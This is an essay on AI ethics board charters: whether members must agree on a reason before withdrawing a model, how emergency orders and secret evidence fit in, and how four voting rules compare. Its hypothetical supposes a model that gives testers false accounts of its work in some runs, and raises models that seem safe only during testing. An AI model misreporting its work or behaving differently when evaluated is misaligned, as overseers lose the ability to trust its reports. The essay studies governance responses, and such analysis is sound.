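A dangerous model can do harm while a board looks for common ground. Courts can usually take months to write an opinion, but the Commerce Department gave Anthropic only hours in June 2026. Meta's Oversight Board has a separate procedure for rapidly reviewing a post in exceptional cases with urgent consequences outside the platform, according to its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. The result binds Meta just as an ordinary decision does.

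A short emergency order doesn't always need less justification than a long one. If a dangerous model does the same amount of harm every week, and a wrongly withdrawn one costs its developer the same amount every week, a shorter order reduces the harm prevented and the developer's potential loss in the same proportion. The board would therefore need just as much evidence for one week as for a year. Urgency can justify acting without a shared reason when waiting would make the harm impossible to undo. If a developer is about to let anyone download its model, a week's delay costs it a week of business, but after the release nobody can recall all the copies.

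Some reasons are also too dangerous to explain in public. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier discuss "infohazards", information that could cause harm if it spread. A board that explained exactly how a model helped with a pathogen might help someone make it. The board could instead publish the vote and the general type of danger, and give the details only to the developer and to security-cleared reviewers.

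Secrecy makes a shared reason harder to reach as well as to publish. Suppose only members 3 and 4 have the clearance needed to read the weapons evidence. Members 1, 2 and 5 cannot responsibly accept a finding they are not allowed to check, so that finding can never get three votes. If the charter required a majority to agree on a reason, this board could not withdraw a model for helping with weapons, however strong the evidence was. Such a rule would make sense only if at least three members had clearance.

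### Unsettled measurement

Board members who seem to disagree about facts may actually disagree about standards. Schuett and his co-authors list the difficulty of setting thresholds and the speed at which risks change among the main obstacles to assessing AI risks. In 2023 they also warned that models might learn to seem safe only during testing.

Suppose a model gives its testers a false account of its own work in 4% of test runs, and all five board members accept this figure. Members 1 and 2 think anything above 1% is unacceptable deception, while the other three would allow 5%. The vote on "the model deceives its overseers" therefore fails by 2 to 3.

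The members of this board agree on the 4% figure, so the board could publish it as a shared finding and list the members' limits separately. The developer would then know that a rate below 1% would satisfy everyone, and a later board could consider whether 1% or 5% was the better limit. If members 3 to 5 doubted the 4% figure because the model might have recognised the test, the board would be disagreeing about evidence, and the developer would need a better test before it could usefully change the model.

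If a charter required a shared reason before scientists had agreed on how to measure deception, members might adopt a weak test simply because it was available, and would then look more certain than they were. But if the charter never required a shared reason, members would have little incentive to improve the tests.

### Unequal costs

The strongest practical objection to requiring a shared reason is that wrongly keeping a dangerous model may be much worse than wrongly withdrawing a harmless one. If it is ten times as bad, the board should withdraw a model when the chance that it is dangerous is more than 1 in 11, or about 9%. At 1 in 11, the expected losses from keeping the model and withdrawing it are equal, because 1/11 × 10 = 10/11 × 1.

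In the earlier example, where members judged each ground correctly 70% of the time and each danger was present in half of all models, two votes out of five for each ground left a 51% chance that at least one danger was real. This is far above the 9% threshold, so keeping the model merely because neither ground had a majority would be a serious mistake. But if each danger is present in only one model in ten, the same votes leave a 1 − 0.9545² = 8.9% chance that at least one is real, and the board should keep the model, though only narrowly. The objection therefore depends on how common dangerous models are and how bad they are, and an AI board may not know either.

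A defender of shared reasons could respond by requiring one for keeping a model in use instead of for withdrawing it. The charter would then allow a model to stay in use only if a majority agreed that it was safe on both counts. In the opening example, three members clear the model of deception and three clear it of helping with weapons, but only member 5 clears it of both. The board would have to withdraw the model because it had no shared reason to keep it.

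Requiring a shared reason favours whatever happens by default when the board fails to agree, so it is not inherently lenient towards developers. A charter's drafters have to decide whether that default should be continued use or withdrawal, and they might choose differently for a model already in hospitals than for one that nobody has used yet.

### What Schuett and his co-authors recommend

The most detailed guide to designing an AI ethics board, by Schuett and colleagues, covers voting at length but does not address whether the majority must share a reason. They expect nearly every board to decide by vote, and they list the choices a company must make, including the size of the majority, how many members must attend, whether members may abstain or vote by proxy, and how often the board meets. They also ask which decisions a board should document, what the record should contain and who may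 read it.

The paper mostly sets out options and avoids recommending one design, on the grounds that the right choice depends on the company. It does warn that if a board needs too large a majority or too many members present, it may be unable to adopt some decisions, which would bias it towards inaction. It also warns that a board will respond badly to emergencies if it cannot call meetings at short notice, or can do so only when the company asks. The paper says boards with legally binding powers would probably be more effective, but that few companies are likely to agree to create one.

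Their first warning applies to a charter that requires a shared reason for withdrawal. Even if the charter asked for only three votes out of five, four votes would not be enough in the opening example without a shared reason.

A technical rule, such as how to count abstentions, can determine whether a shared reason exists. Suppose members 3 and 4, who specialise in biology, abstain from the vote on deception because they feel unqualified to judge it. If the charter counts only the votes cast, the deception ground passes by 2 to 1, and the board can withdraw the model on that ground. If the charter requires a majority of all five members, the ground still fails. The members' beliefs about weapons and their wish to withdraw the model are the same under both rules.

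The record of such votes matters too. In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board circulated minutes to its members within a week but did not publish them. In 2019, Google planned to publish summaries of an outside AI council's discussions, but closed the council a week after announcing it.

### Four rules for the five-member board

A charter could deal with disagreement over reasons in at least four ways. The table shows how each would apply to the opening example if everyone voted honestly.

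| Rule | What happens to the model | What the developer learns | How people could abuse the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reasons required | The board withdraws it by 4 to 1 | Only that the board withdrew it | Members act for motives the charter forbids |
| Majority ground required before acting | It stays in use | Each finding failed by 2 to 3 | Members support a false or very vague ground |
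| Separate signed reasons | The board withdraws it by 4 to 1 | Which two members hold each objection | The developer puts pressure on particular members |
| Act first, joint statement by a deadline | The board withdraws it at once by 4 to 1 | Nothing at first, then the agreed findings, disputed grounds and restart conditions | The board ends the order before it has to explain, or delays the statement |

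A board that doesn't have to give reasons can act within minutes, keep dangerous details secret and protect its members from retaliation. But a member could vote to withdraw a model because she had invested in a rival company, and nobody could tell. The developer would also have to guess what to fix, and other developers what to avoid.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026, describe a similar effect on people in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They warn that if conduct that was normal a month earlier is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". The letter, addressed to the company's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies, gives only their side and does not attribute the firings to a board. Still, it shows how an unexplained decision can make people cautious about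 things nobody meant to forbid.

Requiring a majority ground gives the developer the most protection. Its defenders can say that withdrawing a product used by millions of people is a serious step, and that a board has not proved its case if no three members agree on what is wrong. The rule also gives members a reason to persuade each other. For example, members 1 and 2 could show member 3 their evidence of deception, since they need only one more vote for a majority on that ground.

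But the members could satisfy the rule without agreeing on anything useful. "The model poses an unacceptable risk" would pass by 4 to 1, as would "the model either deceives people or helps them make weapons", which repeats the charter. To prevent this, the charter would have to list the acceptable grounds, which would give power to whoever drafts the list. Members 3 and 4 could also vote for a deception finding they do not believe. The board would then give the developer a clear reason that most of its members reject, which is worse than giving two honest reasons.

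Separate signed reasons avoid that dishonesty. The developer can see that two members want an honest model and two want one that is safer with biology. A careful company would fix both problems, but a less careful one could fix only the easier one, and could also lobby particular members or attack them in public. Because members don't have to agree, they also have little reason to look for common findings, so the next board may inherit four separate opinions without a shared standard.

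Under the fourth rule, the board votes on the action immediately and then has, say, 14 days to publish a joint statement. Suppose all five members of the board in the opening example accept that the model misreported its work in 4% of test runs and answered 30 of 100 restricted questions about pathogens. They can state both figures as agreed findings, then report that members split 2 to 3 on whether the first result amounts to deception and 2 to 3 on whether the second amounts to serious weapons help. For each problem, they would also set a test that the developer must pass before the model can return.

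This rule gives the developer more useful information than the others do, and the board can act as quickly as it could without giving reasons. But the original problem returns when the members vote on the restart conditions. If they vote on each condition separately, both fail, and the statement contains none. If they vote on both together, members 1 to 4 can pass them by 4 to 1, but each of the four must accept a test she considers unnecessary. The charter would need to require a single vote on both conditions.

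A rule requiring a shared reason would also need to specify what happens if the board misses the deadline. If the withdrawal lapses at the deadline, members who want the model back can delay the statement until then. The risk is higher if the statement needs unanimous approval, because member 5 could block it alone. If the withdrawal continues, the four who supported it have little reason to finish the statement. Requiring only three votes would stop one member from blocking the statement, but it would not make a reluctant majority write it.

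A board could also avoid explaining an order by ending it early. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic ran from 12 to 30 June 2026. A 14-day deadline for a statement would have fallen on 26 June, the day Lutnick allowed a limited return of Mythos, but a 30-day deadline would have fallen after the order ended. The duty to explain therefore has to continue after the model returns. Otherwise, a board could stop a model during a rival's launch, lift the order a week later and never give a reason.

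Reasons written after a decision are also less trustworthy. Members who have publicly withdrawn a model may favor evidence that they were right. To reduce this risk, each member could write a short private note of their reasons when they vote, and an outside reviewer could later compare these notes with the joint statement.

Public authorities would have more trouble with this rule than company boards. Under the *BASF* decision, EU commissioners must adopt the reasons together with the order, so an authority bound by *BASF* would need at least brief reasons on the first day. An American court reviewing an agency's order under *Chenery* would have little to examine until the statement appeared, and might reject reasons the agency first gave two weeks after the order. The agency could present the statement as a new decision replacing the emergency order, but that would require a second vote,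 and the order's supporters might no longer have a majority.

Joint statements also take time, and none of the outside boards that Schuett and his co-authors looked at seemed to require full-time work from members. A part-time board that withdraws one or two models a year could probably write a joint statement each time. A standards body that reviews dozens of models might have to keep joint statements for cases in which its members disagree about the reasons, and it could identify those cases only by asking members for their reasons every time.
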